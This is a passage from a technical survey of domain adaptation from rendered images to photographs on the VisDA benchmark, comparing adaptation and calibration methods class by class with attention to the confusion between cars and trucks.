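Both methods improved the lowest-scoring classes. With DAN, bicycle rose from 3% to 47% on COCO, person from 3% to 36% and truck from 4% to 19%. Deep CORAL raised them to 31%, 28% and 19%. On a stronger network, adaptation did not always help trucks. *Minimum Class Confusion for Versatile Domain Adaptation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compiles ResNet-101 results that include DANN, which trains the features so that a second network cannot distinguish renderings from photographs. DANN raised the mean from 52.4% to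 57.4%, but truck fell from 8.5% to 7.8% and plant from 81% to 52%. Plants are about as common in the photographs as in the renderings, so the frequency limit doesn't explain the drop in plant accuracy.

### Self-ensembling

*Self-ensembling for visual domain adaptation* (French, Mackiewicz and Fisher, 2017) describes the method that won the VisDA-2017 competition. It uses two copies of one network, a *student* trained by gradient descent and a *teacher* whose weights are a running average of the student's. After each training step, every teacher weight becomes 99% of its old value plus 1% of the corresponding student weight.

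The student learns from the labelled renderings in the usual way. Each unlabelled photograph goes through both networks, with different random crops, flips and scales. If the teacher's confidence is below 0.9, the photograph is left out of this part of the loss. Otherwise the loss is the squared difference between the two networks' probabilities, which brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

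The last component is a *class-balance loss*, which penalises the student when its average prediction over a batch of photographs is far from uniform. French and colleagues added it after a failure on another task, adapting from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. The error rate fell at first, then rose as the network learned to separate the two datasets and labelled most house numbers "1", the most common digit in that set.

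For a class whose accuracy starts near zero, such as trucks, the threshold keeps out most of the doubtful predictions. But the confident predictions for photographs of trucks may be mostly wrong, so the student gets few correct examples. The class-balance loss counteracts this by raising the truck probability when no photograph in a batch is classified as "truck". The effect is greatest on photographs that already had some truck probability. A batch holds 56 photographs, or fewer than five per class if the shares are equal.

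When added noise was the only random change to the images, the adapted ResNet-152 averaged 74.2% on COCO. Random crops, flips and scaling raised this to 85.4%. Accuracy rose from 68% to 90% for motorcycles, from 72% to 91% for skateboards and from 41% to 66% for cars, but only from 48% to 52% for trucks. French and colleagues left out random stretching and shearing because it increased the confusion between cars and trucks, which they could see only because the competition supplied labels for COCO.

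### Minimum class confusion

Jin and colleagues start from the errors. They report that a source-only model mistakes cars for trucks more than 25% of the time. (This fits awkwardly with the source-only row of their results table, where truck recall is 8.5%. If both figures described one network, it would answer "truck" three times as often for a car as for a truck. The results row also appears in other papers, so the two figures may come from different training runs.)

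Their method, MCC, tries to stop the network from dividing its probability between classes. It first softens the probabilities with a temperature, since overconfident outputs hide which classes the network finds hard to separate. For each pair of classes it then adds up, over a batch of photographs,

$$C_{jj'}=\sum_i w_i\,\hat p_{ij}\,\hat p_{ij'},$$

where $\hat p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ for photograph $i$, and $w_i$ gives more weight to more certain predictions. A photograph with 0.5 for car and 0.5 for truck adds 0.25 times its weight to the car–truck entry. One with 0.99 for car and 0.01 for truck adds about 0.01 times its weight. MCC divides each row by its sum. The loss is the total of the entries off the diagonal, divided by the number of classes.

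MCC divides each row of its confusion matrix by the row's sum. This helps weak classes because every row then counts equally, however rarely the network predicts that class. If every photograph had a truck probability of 2%, 98% of the truck row would lie off the diagonal. The loss falls if the truck probability is concentrated in a few photographs, which the network then confidently classifies as trucks. This pushes the network to predict every class at least sometimes, without fixing how often. Minimising entropy makes each prediction more certain but doesn't push the network to predict every class. In Jin and colleagues' table, entropy minimisation reaches a mean accuracy of 57.0%, with 27% on knife and 16% on truck, while MCC reaches 78.8%, with 93% on knife and 37% on truck.

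The method does little to correct confident mistakes. In one example, an image of a lamp that the network classifies as a bicycle with high confidence has a confusion value of 0.011, compared with 0.848 for an image whose prediction is split between calculator and phone. Jin and colleagues count this as an advantage, because confident errors hardly disturb the estimate. But a truck labeled "car" with high confidence also adds almost nothing to the loss, so the loss barely corrects it.

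### Pseudo-labels without the source images

*Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020) introduced SHOT, which adapts a source-only network trained on renderings without needing the renderings themselves. This is useful when the source data is private, and the network is also much smaller than the data (173 megabytes, against 7.9 gigabytes for the VisDA renderings). SHOT freezes the final classifier and retrains the layers before it so that the features of the photographs fit that classifier.

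One part of the loss makes the prediction for each photograph more certain. Another, the diversity term, makes the average prediction over the whole target as uniform as possible:

$$L_{\text{div}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar p_k\log\bar p_k,$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average probability of class $k$. Without it, the network could give every photograph the same class with complete certainty.

Greater certainty can harden a mistake, as Liang and colleagues show with a photograph that belongs to the second of five classes and gets probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Making the prediction more certain may push it to 1 for the wrong class. To counter this, SHOT gives each photograph a *pseudo-label*, a guessed label that training then treats as correct. It computes a centre for each class,

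$$c_k=\frac{\sum_i \hat p_{ik}\,g_i}{\sum_i \hat p_{ik}},$$

with $g_i$ the features of photograph $i$, and labels each photograph by the nearest centre. It recomputes the centres from those labels, assigns the labels again, and trains on them. The procedure repeats with each pass through the photographs.

This can help a class with near-zero accuracy recover. Every photograph contributes to the truck centre in proportion to its truck probability, so the centre exists even if "truck" is never the most probable answer. Photographs for which "truck" came second may then be closer to that centre than to any other. But the centre can be badly placed. Suppose the average truck probability is 0.15 for photographs of trucks and 0.10 for photographs of cars. With about 10,400 cars and 5,500 trucks in COCO, cars would contribute 1,040 to the weight of the truck centre and trucks only 825.

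Liang and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately. On VisDA, training for confident predictions alone gave a mean accuracy of 63.3%, and adding the diversity term raised it to 80.4%. Adding pseudo-labels raised it to 82.9%, whether they came from the centres or from the most probable class. When pseudo-labels were used without the other two terms, those from the centres did better (80.7% against 76.6%).

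### Results by class

The table gives accuracy in per cent on the COCO photographs. The source-only column gives results for the network that SHOT started from. BUPT, the team that came third in the competition, reduced MMD and combined features from several networks trained on ImageNet. The results for DAN, Deep CORAL, BUPT and self-ensembling come from Peng and colleagues.

| Class | Source-only (ResNet-101) | DAN (AlexNet) | Deep CORAL (AlexNet) | BUPT | Self-ensembling (ResNet-152) | MCC (ResNet-101) | SHOT (ResNet-101) |
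|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 61 | 71 | 76 | 96 | 97 | 88 | 94 |
| Knife | 6 | 49 | 48 | 88 | 96 | 93 | 95 |
| Plant | 57 | 64 | 56 | 88 | 96 | 89 | 92 |
| Horse | 66 | 61 | 45 | 95 | 95 | 90 | 93 |
| Motorcycle | 82 | 72 | 55 | 95 | 92 | 85 | 81 |
| Skateboard | 31 | 28 | 28 | 69 | 92 | 74 | 89 |
| Bicycle | 22 | 47 | 31 | 70 | 87 | 80 | 89 |
| Train | 85 | 70 | 60 | 95 | 87 | 85 | 86 |
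| Bus | 51 | 67 | 60 | 83 | 84 | 81 | 80 |
| Person | 23 | 36 | 28 | 71 | 82 | 72 | 80 |
| Car | 68 | 31 | 35 | 56 | 64 | 72 | 57 |
| Truck | 8 | 19 | 19 | 28 | 54 | 37 | 58 |
| Mean | 46.6 | 51.6 | 45.5 | 77.8 | 85.5 | 78.8 | 82.9 |

The networks differ, so the columns are not a fair comparison of the methods. Accuracy before adaptation varies even for the same architecture. The source-only ResNet-101 that Jin and colleagues list recognises 53% of bicycles, while the one that Liang and colleagues trained themselves recognises 22%. Both recognise about 8% of trucks.

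Adaptation worked especially well for knife, which started lower than truck in the SHOT experiment and finished at 95%. A class that starts near zero can therefore still recover. Bicycle, skateboard and person also recovered most of the way. Car and truck have the lowest accuracy in the last four columns.

Car may have become the greater failure, although truck has the lower accuracy in three of those four columns. An AlexNet trained on labelled COCO photographs gets 65% of trucks and 86% of cars right. Self-ensembling is 11 points below this reference on trucks and 22 below on cars, and SHOT is 7 below on trucks and 29 below on cars. A newer reference network would probably widen all four gaps. Labelling errors must account for some of the missing accuracy, since Ringwald and Stiefelhagen found many trucks among the images labelled "car".

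SHOT also traded accuracy on cars for accuracy on trucks. Truck accuracy rose by 50 points and car accuracy fell by 10, so it recognised about 2,800 more trucks and 1,100 fewer cars. Because COCO has so many cars, this trade raises mean per-class accuracy more than overall accuracy. When classes are weighted by size, overall accuracy is about 79% for SHOT and 77% for MCC, a gap less than half the one between their means.

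The split between cars and trucks also varies between training runs, though the mean accuracy hides this. Over five runs of self-ensembling with crops, flips and scaling, French and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.2 points for the mean. The standard deviation was 4.5 points for car, 2.4 for truck, and at most 1.7 for every other class.

The weak classes are different on the YouTube frames. The winning entry averaged the predictions of five networks and reached a mean accuracy of 92.8%, with truck at 93.3% and car at 97.2%. Its lowest accuracy was on person, at 75.3%, followed by motorcycle at 86.3%.

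Peng and colleagues describe the best competition results as on par with training on the target itself. This holds for mean accuracy, which was 93.4% for their ResNeXt-152 trained on real images, but not for people. That network's accuracy on people was 92%, 17 points above the winning entry's. The winning entry made up for this mainly by doing better on skateboards, knives and bicycles.

### How a confusion between two classes becomes fixed

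Confidence thresholds and pseudo-labels treat some of the network's own predictions as correct. French and colleagues acknowledge that high confidence does not guarantee a correct prediction, but rely on a positive correlation between confidence and accuracy. That correlation holds over all photographs but may fail among trucks alone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the teacher is given 100 photographs of trucks. It labels 50 of them "car" and 10 "truck" with confidence above 0.9, and its confidence on the other 40 is lower. The student then trains on 50 trucks labeled "car" and 10 labeled "truck". The running average passes the student's changes to the teacher, which may then label the other 40 with high confidence too, mostly as cars. Random cropping may not prevent this, because the network may still classify a truck as a car after the image is cropped.

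In their experiments with small images, French and colleagues kept the network from the point in training when the most photographs passed the confidence threshold. This method needs no labels, but it can favor a network that confidently classifies trucks as cars, because those photographs pass the threshold as easily as correctly classified ones.

Adaptation repaired the knife class, perhaps because no other class in the benchmark looks much like a knife. The source-only errors on knives may then have been scattered over several classes at low confidence, so a little pressure towards class balance would have been enough to group the knives together. Trucks, by contrast, resemble cars and buses. A result from the version of the benchmark with an added "unknown" class weakly supports this explanation. In the test by Peng and colleagues with equal numbers of known and unknown objects, a source-only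 network recognised no knives at all, and self-ensembling raised this only to 31%. The unknown class contained dozens of other kinds of object that knives could be confused with, but the renderings were different too.

Starting near zero on *every* class is worse, because there are no good predictions to build on. Peng and colleagues tried the same methods on object detection, which also requires locating each object. On a scale from 0 to 1, the source-only detector scored 0.06 on photographs, compared with 0.35 for a detector trained on photographs. When self-ensembling began, no prediction passed the confidence threshold, so the teacher provided no training signal. Many predictions passed later, but the score ended at 0.02. Deep CORAL aligned the covariances, and its loss fell by about five orders of magnitude, but the score still dropped to 0.04.

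### Balanced predictions on unbalanced targets

The class-balance loss and SHOT's diversity term both push the model to predict all classes equally often. This helps stop it from absorbing a weak class into a strong one, but it assumes that the target data are roughly balanced. French and colleagues expect their class-balance loss to do harm when class sizes are very unequal.

If a target set holds 900 cars and 100 trucks and the network has to divide its predictions equally, it must label at least 400 cars "truck". Recall for cars is then at most 56%, and at most 20% of the images labelled "truck" can be trucks. Recall for trucks could still be perfect, so mean per-class accuracy could be as high as 78%, which might look respectable.

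COCO is less extreme, but if predictions were split equally, each class would get 8.3% of the photographs and car accuracy could not exceed 44%. SHOT without pseudo-labels lowered car accuracy from 68% to 51%. MCC does not push predictions towards equal shares, and its car accuracy of 72% is 12 points above the source-only figure in the same table. Truck accuracy was still low after MCC, at 37%. Self-ensembling gives its balance loss a weight of only 0.01, which may be why its car accuracy stayed well above 44%. These comparisons mix methods and starting points. Training SHOT on the same photographs, with cars cut to 8.3% of the set, would be a cleaner test.

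In the "unknown" task, Peng and colleagues increased the share of unknown objects in the target from equal numbers of known and unknown objects to ten unknown objects for every known one. Self-ensembling's accuracy then fell from 33% to 11% on trucks, from 76% to 40% on skateboards and from 63% to 46% on people, but it did not fall on cars or motorcycles. An adversarial method designed for unknown objects also fell from 32% to 0% on trucks, so an assumption that classes are equally common cannot be the only cause.

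One remedy is to replace the equal class shares with the true ones, if they are known. Estimating them from unlabelled photographs is harder, because the procedure Lemberger and Panico describe assumes each class looks the same in both domains.

### The part played by real photographs

All the successful results so far come from networks pretrained on ImageNet, a set of real photographs labeled by people. When Peng and colleagues repeated self-ensembling from random weights, mean accuracy on COCO dropped from 85.5% to 10.4%, barely above the 8.3% expected from guessing.

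Knife still seemed to do well, at 70%. Plant was at 29%, and no other class exceeded 6%. The network seems to have often answered "knife" regardless of the image, rather than recognizing knives. If a network ignored the image and answered "knife" 70% of the time, its recall for knives would be 70%, and the recalls of all 12 classes would add up to 100%. Here they add up to about 125%. On YouTube, the same training gave a mean of 12.6%, with knife at 66% and motorcycle at 54%.

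The winning team's network reached 43% accuracy on COCO with pretraining alone, 10% with adaptation alone, and 85.5% with both. Adaptation nearly doubled the accuracy of a pretrained network but did almost nothing for one that started from random weights, so its contribution depends on pretraining and can't be separated from it. Several other adaptation methods showed the same pattern, and none reached 20% from random weights.

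The renderings seem to matter less than the size of the training set suggests. A pretrained, adapted network needed only 480 of them, whereas the network without pretraining kept improving as Peng and colleagues added more. The pretrained network could probably already tell most of these objects apart in photographs, and the renderings mainly showed it which label, such as "knife", went with each group. More elaborate renderings may therefore not help, and the cluttered synthetic backgrounds described in the previous section made the adapted network less accurate.

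Tang and Jia's long pretraining on varied renderings helped a source-only network about as much as ImageNet pretraining did, so photographs may not be the only source of good features. But the network's mean accuracy stayed far below that of the best adapted networks.

### Captions and CLIP

The class results above come from convolutional networks from 2020 and earlier, and may not hold for newer models. More recent methods often use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. *TRUST* (Litrico, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to predict the class from the captions of source images, then applies it to the captions of unlabelled target images. These predictions become pseudo-labels for training an image classifier, and *TRUST* uses CLIP to judge them.

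A caption can be wrong or beside the point, so TRUST gives each pseudo-label a weight. CLIP scores how well the image matches its own caption and every other caption in the batch of $B$ images, and the weight is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}e^{s_{ij}}},$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$. CLIP stays fixed throughout. Litrico and colleagues argue that this avoids *confirmation bias*, their term for the cycle in which a network's own mistakes become its training labels.

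This matters for a class with near-zero accuracy, because a photograph whose caption mentions a truck can get the label "truck" even though the image classifier has never given that answer. But when four images in a batch have the same caption, none can have a weight above one quarter, however accurate the caption is. Classes whose images often have stock captions therefore count for less.

The method also relies more heavily on real images. Its captions come from the web pages where the images appeared or from a captioning model. The VisDA renderings and crops were not collected with captions, so a model presumably has to write them. A model that writes "a truck parked on a street" has already recognised the truck, so the method's success would be weak evidence of what a classifier can learn from rendered trucks.

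Litrico and colleagues report an improvement of 2.10% on VisDA over the best earlier method. If that means percentage points of mean accuracy across the 12 classes, it could come from a gain of about two points on every class or about 25 points on trucks alone.

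## Whether confidence stays trustworthy, overall and for each class

Self-ensembling and pseudo-labelling both rely on a network's confident predictions being mostly right. On the VisDA photographs, that confidence is often misplaced. In *PseudoCal*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained networks with six adaptation methods and measured each network's expected calibration error (ECE). The network trained with minimum class confusion (MCC) classified 78% of the photographs correctly and had an ECE of 17.4%.

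If this network was overconfident at every level of confidence, as adapted networks usually are, its average confidence was 78 + 17.4 = 95.4%. Correct predictions can account for at most 78 of those points, even if the network was 100% confident in all of them. At least 17.4 points must therefore come from the 22% of photographs it got wrong, so its average confidence on those was at least 17.4/22, or 79%. The same calculation gives a minimum of 43% for the best calibrated of the six networks.

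Adaptation itself may make confidence less trustworthy. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2020) compared source-only and adapted networks on Office-Home, which covers 65 kinds of object in artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs. The newest adaptation method had higher accuracy than the source-only network, but also a higher ECE. For some methods, such as MCC and SHOT, the likely reason is that they reward confident predictions on unlabelled photographs, whether or not those predictions are correct.

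### Temperature scaling

The last layer of a network produces one score per class, called a *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues tested in 2017, divides all the logits by one number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A $T$ above 1 lowers the confidence on every image, and a $T$ below 1 raises it. The network's weights do not change. The usual choice of $T$ minimises the average of $-\ln \hat p_y$ over labelled images that the network has not trained on, where $\hat p_y$ is the probability given to the true class.

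Hu and colleagues point out that a smaller $T$ lowers this loss on images the network gets right but raises it on images the network gets wrong. The best $T$ therefore depends on how many mistakes the network makes and how confident it is in them. Networks make very few mistakes on a validation set of renderings, since even AlexNet classified 99.9% of held-out VisDA renderings correctly.

Suppose that a network with 12 classes always gives its chosen class a logit 7 higher than each of the others. Its confidence is then

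$$\frac{1}{1+11e^{-7/T}},$$

which is 99% at $T=1$. If the network gets 99% of the renderings right, $T=1$ is correct for them. If it produces the same logits on photographs but gets only half of them right, it needs $T=7/\ln 11$, or about 2.9. Nothing in the renderings would reveal this.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019) is the usual reference for how calibration worsens under dataset shift. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration gets worse even where models keep some of their accuracy. Temperature scaling was among the methods that failed to stay calibrated. Much of this early evidence comes from photographs altered with noise, blur and similar effects. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues warn that such findings may not hold for more realistic shifts (*Where are we with calibration under dataset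 shift in image classification?*, 2025).

On VisDA, fitting a temperature on renderings helps a little. It lowered the average ECE of Hu and colleagues' six networks from 16.2% to 12.7%. When Wang and colleagues did the same for a network adapted with the MDD method, ECE fell only from 30.5% to 29.1%, but fitting the temperature on labelled photographs lowered it to 7.4%. A single temperature can therefore remove most of the overall calibration error, but it is hard to find without labelled photographs.

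### Reweighting the renderings

Wang and colleagues' method, TransCal, still chooses $T$ on labelled renderings but gives more weight to those that resemble photographs. It relies on an identity known as *importance weighting*. If $p(x)$ is the density of source images and $q(x)$ that of target images, then for any loss $L$

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[L]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\bigl[w(x)\,L\bigr],\qquad w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

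These densities are unknown, so TransCal estimates their ratio. It trains a logistic regression on the adapted network's features to tell renderings from photographs. If the two sets are the same size and the regression gives an image $x$ the probability $h(x)$ of being a rendering, the estimated weight is $(1-h(x))/h(x)$. TransCal then chooses the $T$ that minimises the weighted ECE on held-out renderings.

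The weights can be very unequal. A rendering with $h=0.99$ gets a weight of about 0.01, while one with $h=0.5$ gets a weight of 1 and counts as much as 99 of the others, so a few renderings can determine the result. TransCal therefore raises every weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, which it sets together with $T$. With $\lambda=0.5$, a rendering with $h=0.5$ counts as much as ten with $h=0.99$, and with $\lambda=0$ all renderings count equally. A further correction reduces the random error in the estimate by using quantities whose average is known, such as the weights, which should average 1.

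The method assumes that the same image would have the same label probabilities in both domains. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which is about language models used as judges, adds the other standard condition for importance weighting, that the source must cover the target. If some photographs don't resemble any rendering, no weighting of the renderings can represent them.

Adaptation makes this condition easier to meet because it brings the features of photographs and renderings closer together. But it can break the first condition for a failing class. Suppose the network gives photographs of trucks features similar to those of rendered cars. The rendered cars then get high weights because they resemble photographs, and the network classifies them correctly. As a result, the weighted estimate makes the network's confidence look justified in the same region where it misclassifies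 trucks.

### Calibrating on blended photographs

PseudoCal, the method of Hu and colleagues, needs neither renderings nor labels. It builds an artificial validation set from the unlabelled photographs in four steps:

1. The network predicts a class for every photograph.
2. PseudoCal pairs photographs that have different predicted classes and blends each pair pixel by pixel, with 65% of one and 35% of the other.
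3. It labels each blend with the predicted class of the photograph that contributes 65%.
4. The network classifies the blends, and ordinary temperature scaling finds the best $T$ for them.

The network gets some blends "wrong", meaning its answer differs from the assigned label. Hu and colleagues assume that photographs of a class form a cluster and that mistakes occur mostly near the boundaries between clusters. If so, blending should change the network's answer mainly for photographs near a boundary, and confidence should relate to accuracy in about the same way for blends as for real photographs.

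The blending is essential because if the predicted classes were used as labels for the original photographs, every prediction would count as correct, and the best $T$ would make the network even more confident. In one test on office objects, calibrating this way raised ECE from 16.4% to 32.5%, while PseudoCal lowered it to 4.4%.

The table shows ECE in per cent on the VisDA photographs for networks adapted with five methods. The figures for ATDOC, BNM and MCC come from Hu and colleagues. Those for MDD and MCD come from Wang and colleagues, whose work predates PseudoCal. CPCS is an earlier method based on importance weighting.

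| Calibration | ATDOC | BNM | MCC | MDD | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 17.1 | 17.4 | 30.5 | 25.7 |
| Temperature fitted on renderings | 10.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 | 29.1 | 23.2 |
| CPCS | 16.7 | 15.4 | 7.1 | 30.4 | 22.9 |
| TransCal | 6.4 | 8.8 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 7.8 |
| PseudoCal | 5.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 | – | – |
| Temperature fitted on labelled photographs | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 7.4 | 1.8 |

PseudoCal calibrates the MCC network almost as well as labelled photographs do, but falls further short on ATDOC. Over all six of Hu and colleagues' networks, its average ECE was about 4.5%, compared with 7.2% for TransCal. That lead comes entirely from the three networks in the table. On the other three, the average ECE, calculated from the reported averages, is about 5.8% for PseudoCal and 5.3% for TransCal. Results also vary a good deal between studies. Before calibration, Hu and colleagues' MCD network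 had an ECE of 17.6%, eight points lower than Wang and colleagues' MCD network.

The blends resemble the photographs well as a group but poorly one by one. Hu and colleagues checked how often the network was right on both a blend and its main photograph, or wrong on both. On a task where the network got 67.5% of the photographs right, the two results agreed 62% of the time, compared with the 56% expected from two unrelated sets of answers that are each 67.5% right. The group resemblance is enough for choosing one temperature, which depends only on the overall pattern, but it gives little reason to trust results from the blends for any particular class.

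For example, if the network confidently classifies a photograph of a truck as a car, PseudoCal labels the blend "car". The network may well classify the blend as a car too, and PseudoCal then counts that prediction as correct. The cluster assumption fails here because the truck lies deep inside the wrong cluster rather than near a boundary.

Hu and colleagues also tested source-only networks on street scenes, where the network assigns a class to every pixel. ECE on real streets was 7.9% after training on images from the video game GTA5 and 23.1% after training on SYNTHIA, a rendered city. PseudoCal lowered these figures to 5.7% and 16.0%. For GTA5, a temperature fitted on source images did better (4.6%), and averaging the predictions of several networks did better still (2.7%). Each pixel counts as one sample, so road and buildings dominate these results, and thin objects such as poles hardly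 affect them.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer work has not produced a method that works reliably everywhere. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including new hospitals, scanners and locations, but none of the tasks goes from synthetic images to photographs. Methods designed for shift did not reliably beat simpler ones. For single networks, the most consistent choice was ordinary temperature scaling with unrelated texture pictures added to the validation set, about one for every ten ordinary images. This often improved calibration under shift but made it worse on images like those used for training. The texture pictures probably just raise the temperature, which helps whenever the network is overconfident on the target.

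That method needs no photographs of the target, so it would suit someone who has only synthetic images. It is unclear whether it raises the temperature enough for a gap as wide as VisDA's.

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, first estimates the network's accuracy on the target, then multiplies the source accuracy in each confidence bin by the ratio of target to source accuracy. If the network gets 98% of the source images right and an estimated 49% of the target images, a bin with 90% accuracy on the source is assigned 45%. Penso then calibrates the target confidence against these scaled accuracies. He reports that existing methods often fail when the gap between the domains is large. His method depends on a good estimate of target accuracy, and it applies the same ratio to every class in a bin, though cars and trucks may need very different ratios.

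*Expectation Consistency Loss* (Dong, Jiang and Yang, 2026) shows that a network can stay calibrated even when source and target images look very different, provided that, among images with the same confidence, the average true probability of each class is the same in both domains. The method adds a training loss that penalises differences in this average. The true probabilities are unknown, so an extra output layer, trained on the labelled source images, estimates them. If that layer and the classifier both mistake trucks for cars, the loss cannot correct the error.

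The hardest of the digit tasks was transferring from handwritten digits to house numbers. For LeNet-5, a small network, ECE was 61.9% without calibration, 63.7% with TransCal, 52.4% with PseudoCal and 21.5% with the new loss. For DenseNet, a larger network, the new loss lowered ECE from 80.8% to 38.4%. A temperature-type calibration with house-number labels would show how much of this error is avoidable. Another calibration loss that used such labels lowered ECE to about 1% for both networks. PseudoCal did well on the easier digit tasks, including one where it lowered LeNet-5's ECE from 27.3% to 9.1%. Its weakness on house numbers fits Hu and colleagues' warning that it may fail when the predicted labels are very poor.

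For tasks that classify each pixel, such as labelling street scenes, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DA-Cal*, build calibration into the adaptation. They noticed that accuracy dropped when a network trained on its own probabilities instead of its single best guess for each pixel. Well-calibrated probabilities should work about as well as the best guesses, so they blame the drop on poor calibration and train the network to be better calibrated. They report better calibration and somewhat better accuracy. But in object detection, *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of methods that transfer detectors between domains, finds no standard method that optimises accuracy and calibration together.

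The results so far concern renderings, drawings and photographs. *Is Synthetic Data All We Need?* (Singh et al., 2024) tested models trained on images from text-to-image generators. Models trained without class labels or on images paired with text were comparable to or better than counterparts trained on photographs on several measures, including calibration, but they were much more sensitive to noise and to deliberately misleading changes in the image. The favourable result does not extend to ordinary classifiers trained on generated images with class labels, the closest counterpart to VisDA's source-only networks.

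How a model learns its features may therefore matter as much as whether its training images are synthetic. Similarly, Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers that started from large pretrained models were clearly better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch, and that model size did not explain the difference.

### What one temperature does to a failing class

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, which doesn't change their order. The most probable class for each image therefore stays the same, and so do the recall and precision of every class. For example, a network that recognises 4% of trucks before scaling will still recognise 4% of them afterwards.

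Temperature scaling also cannot correct the confidence of one class alone, because raising $T$ lowers the confidence on every image. If the classifier is 95% confident on every photograph in the invented test set of 700 cars, 200 trucks and 100 knives, and its overall accuracy is 77.5%, then ECE is 17.5%. If the two other classes always share the remaining probability equally, a temperature of about 1.9 lowers every confidence to 77.5% and ECE to zero. The last two columns give the gap between confidence and recall in percentage points.

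| True class | Recall | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 95% | 0 | −17.5 |
| Truck | 10% | +85 | +67.5 |
| Knife | 90% | +5 | −12.5 |
| All photographs | 77.5% | +17.5 | 0 |

The classifier is still overconfident by 67.5 points on trucks. Its confidence on cars matched its accuracy exactly before, but it is now underconfident on them. The average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the three classes has grown from 30 points to 32.5, although expected calibration error (ECE) has fallen to zero.

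A higher temperature would not solve this, because the most probable of $K$ classes always has a probability of at least $1/K$. With three classes, confidence on trucks can never fall below 33%. With VisDA's 12 classes, the limit is 8.3%. The source-only AlexNet recognised fewer than 4% of the trucks, bicycles and people on COCO, so no temperature could bring its confidence on those photographs down to its accuracy.

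### Separate corrections for each class

More flexible methods adjust the classes separately. *Vector scaling* multiplies each logit by its own number and adds an offset, while *matrix scaling* lets every logit influence every other. Dirichlet calibration, which Kull and colleagues introduced in 2019, does the same with the logarithms of the probabilities:

$$\hat q=\text{softmax}(W\ln \hat p+b)$$

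Here $\hat p$ is the network's list of $K$ probabilities, $W$ is a $K\times K$ table of weights and $b$ is a list of $K$ offsets. Temperature scaling is the special case where $b$ is zero and $W$ has $1/T$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The formula follows from an assumption about the network's outputs. Suppose that, for images of class $j$, the probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for lists of numbers that sum to one. Its density is proportional to $\prod_k \hat p_k^{\,\alpha_{jk}-1}$, where the numbers $\alpha_{jk}$ describe what outputs are typical for that class. By Bayes' rule, the log-probability that the image belongs to class $j$ is then

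$$\sum_k(\alpha_{jk}-1)\ln \hat p_k+\text{a constant for class } j,$$

up to a term that is the same for all classes. The weights are the numbers $\alpha_{jk}-1$, and the offset includes how common the class is.

Unlike a temperature, this correction can change the predicted class. Suppose a photograph of a truck gets 60% for car, 35% for truck and 5% for knife, and a photograph of a car gets 90%, 5% and 5%. An offset of $\ln 2$ for truck doubles its probability before the three are rescaled to sum to 100%. The first photograph then gets 52% for truck, so the prediction becomes correct, and the second still gets 86% for car. But if photographs of trucks and cars get the same probabilities, no correction of the outputs can separate them.

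Dirichlet calibration needs labelled images of every class. It has 156 parameters to fit with 12 classes and about a million with 1,000, so Kull and colleagues penalise large offsets and large off-diagonal weights. Measuring calibration for each class also takes many images, because 50 photographs of trucks sorted into 15 confidence bins leave only about three per bin. The same 50 photographs are enough to estimate a recall of 10% with a standard error of about four percentage points. Anyone who has them can therefore identify the failing class from its recall, and could also add them to the training set.

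Vector and matrix scaling fit more parameters than temperature scaling, and fitting them on renderings made calibration worse on VisDA. Averaged over Hu and colleagues' six networks, ECE rose from 16.2% without calibration to 17.3% with vector scaling and 18.9% with matrix scaling, whereas a single temperature lowered it. Wang and colleagues attribute similar results for matrix scaling to overfitting. Fitting on renderings probably adds another cause, because corrections that suit rendered trucks may not suit photographed ones.

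Few methods try to calibrate each class on an unlabelled target. Dong and colleagues compare five earlier methods for calibration under shift, including TransCal and PseudoCal, and find that all of them address only the confidence of the predicted class. Their own loss has a class-wise version, which groups images by the probability of a given class, such as "truck", instead of by overall confidence. They report that it often achieves the lowest class-wise ECE on digits, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and a version of ImageNet with sketches. However, class-wise ECE is still an average over classes, and they did not test a shift from renderings to photographs.

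### Confident absorption and scattered errors

A class with 10% recall can fail in different ways. In *confident absorption*, the network assigns most photographs of the class to one other class with high confidence, for instance 85% of trucks to "car" at 95% confidence. In *scattered errors*, it spreads the photographs over many classes with low confidence, for instance skateboards over eleven other classes at 20% confidence. Mixed cases are possible, such as when the network classifies all trucks as cars but at 40% confidence.

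Recall cannot distinguish these cases. Telling them apart means also measuring, for each true class, how the wrong predictions are distributed over the other classes and the average confidence of those predictions. Both measurements need labelled photographs.

Calibration also affects the two kinds differently. A network that classifies skateboards with 20% confidence and gets 10% of them right is only 10 points overconfident on them, and its low confidence is a usable warning. If it is very overconfident on the other classes, a temperature high enough to correct the pooled predictions may even make it underconfident on skateboards. But trucks absorbed into the car class stay among the more confident predictions at any temperature, mixed in with correctly classified cars.

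The VisDA results contain some indirect evidence about whether confidence stays trustworthy. AlexNet's near-zero recall for trucks, bicycles and people is not enough to answer the question, because a network that rarely predicts "truck" could label trucks as one other class or as several, with any level of confidence.

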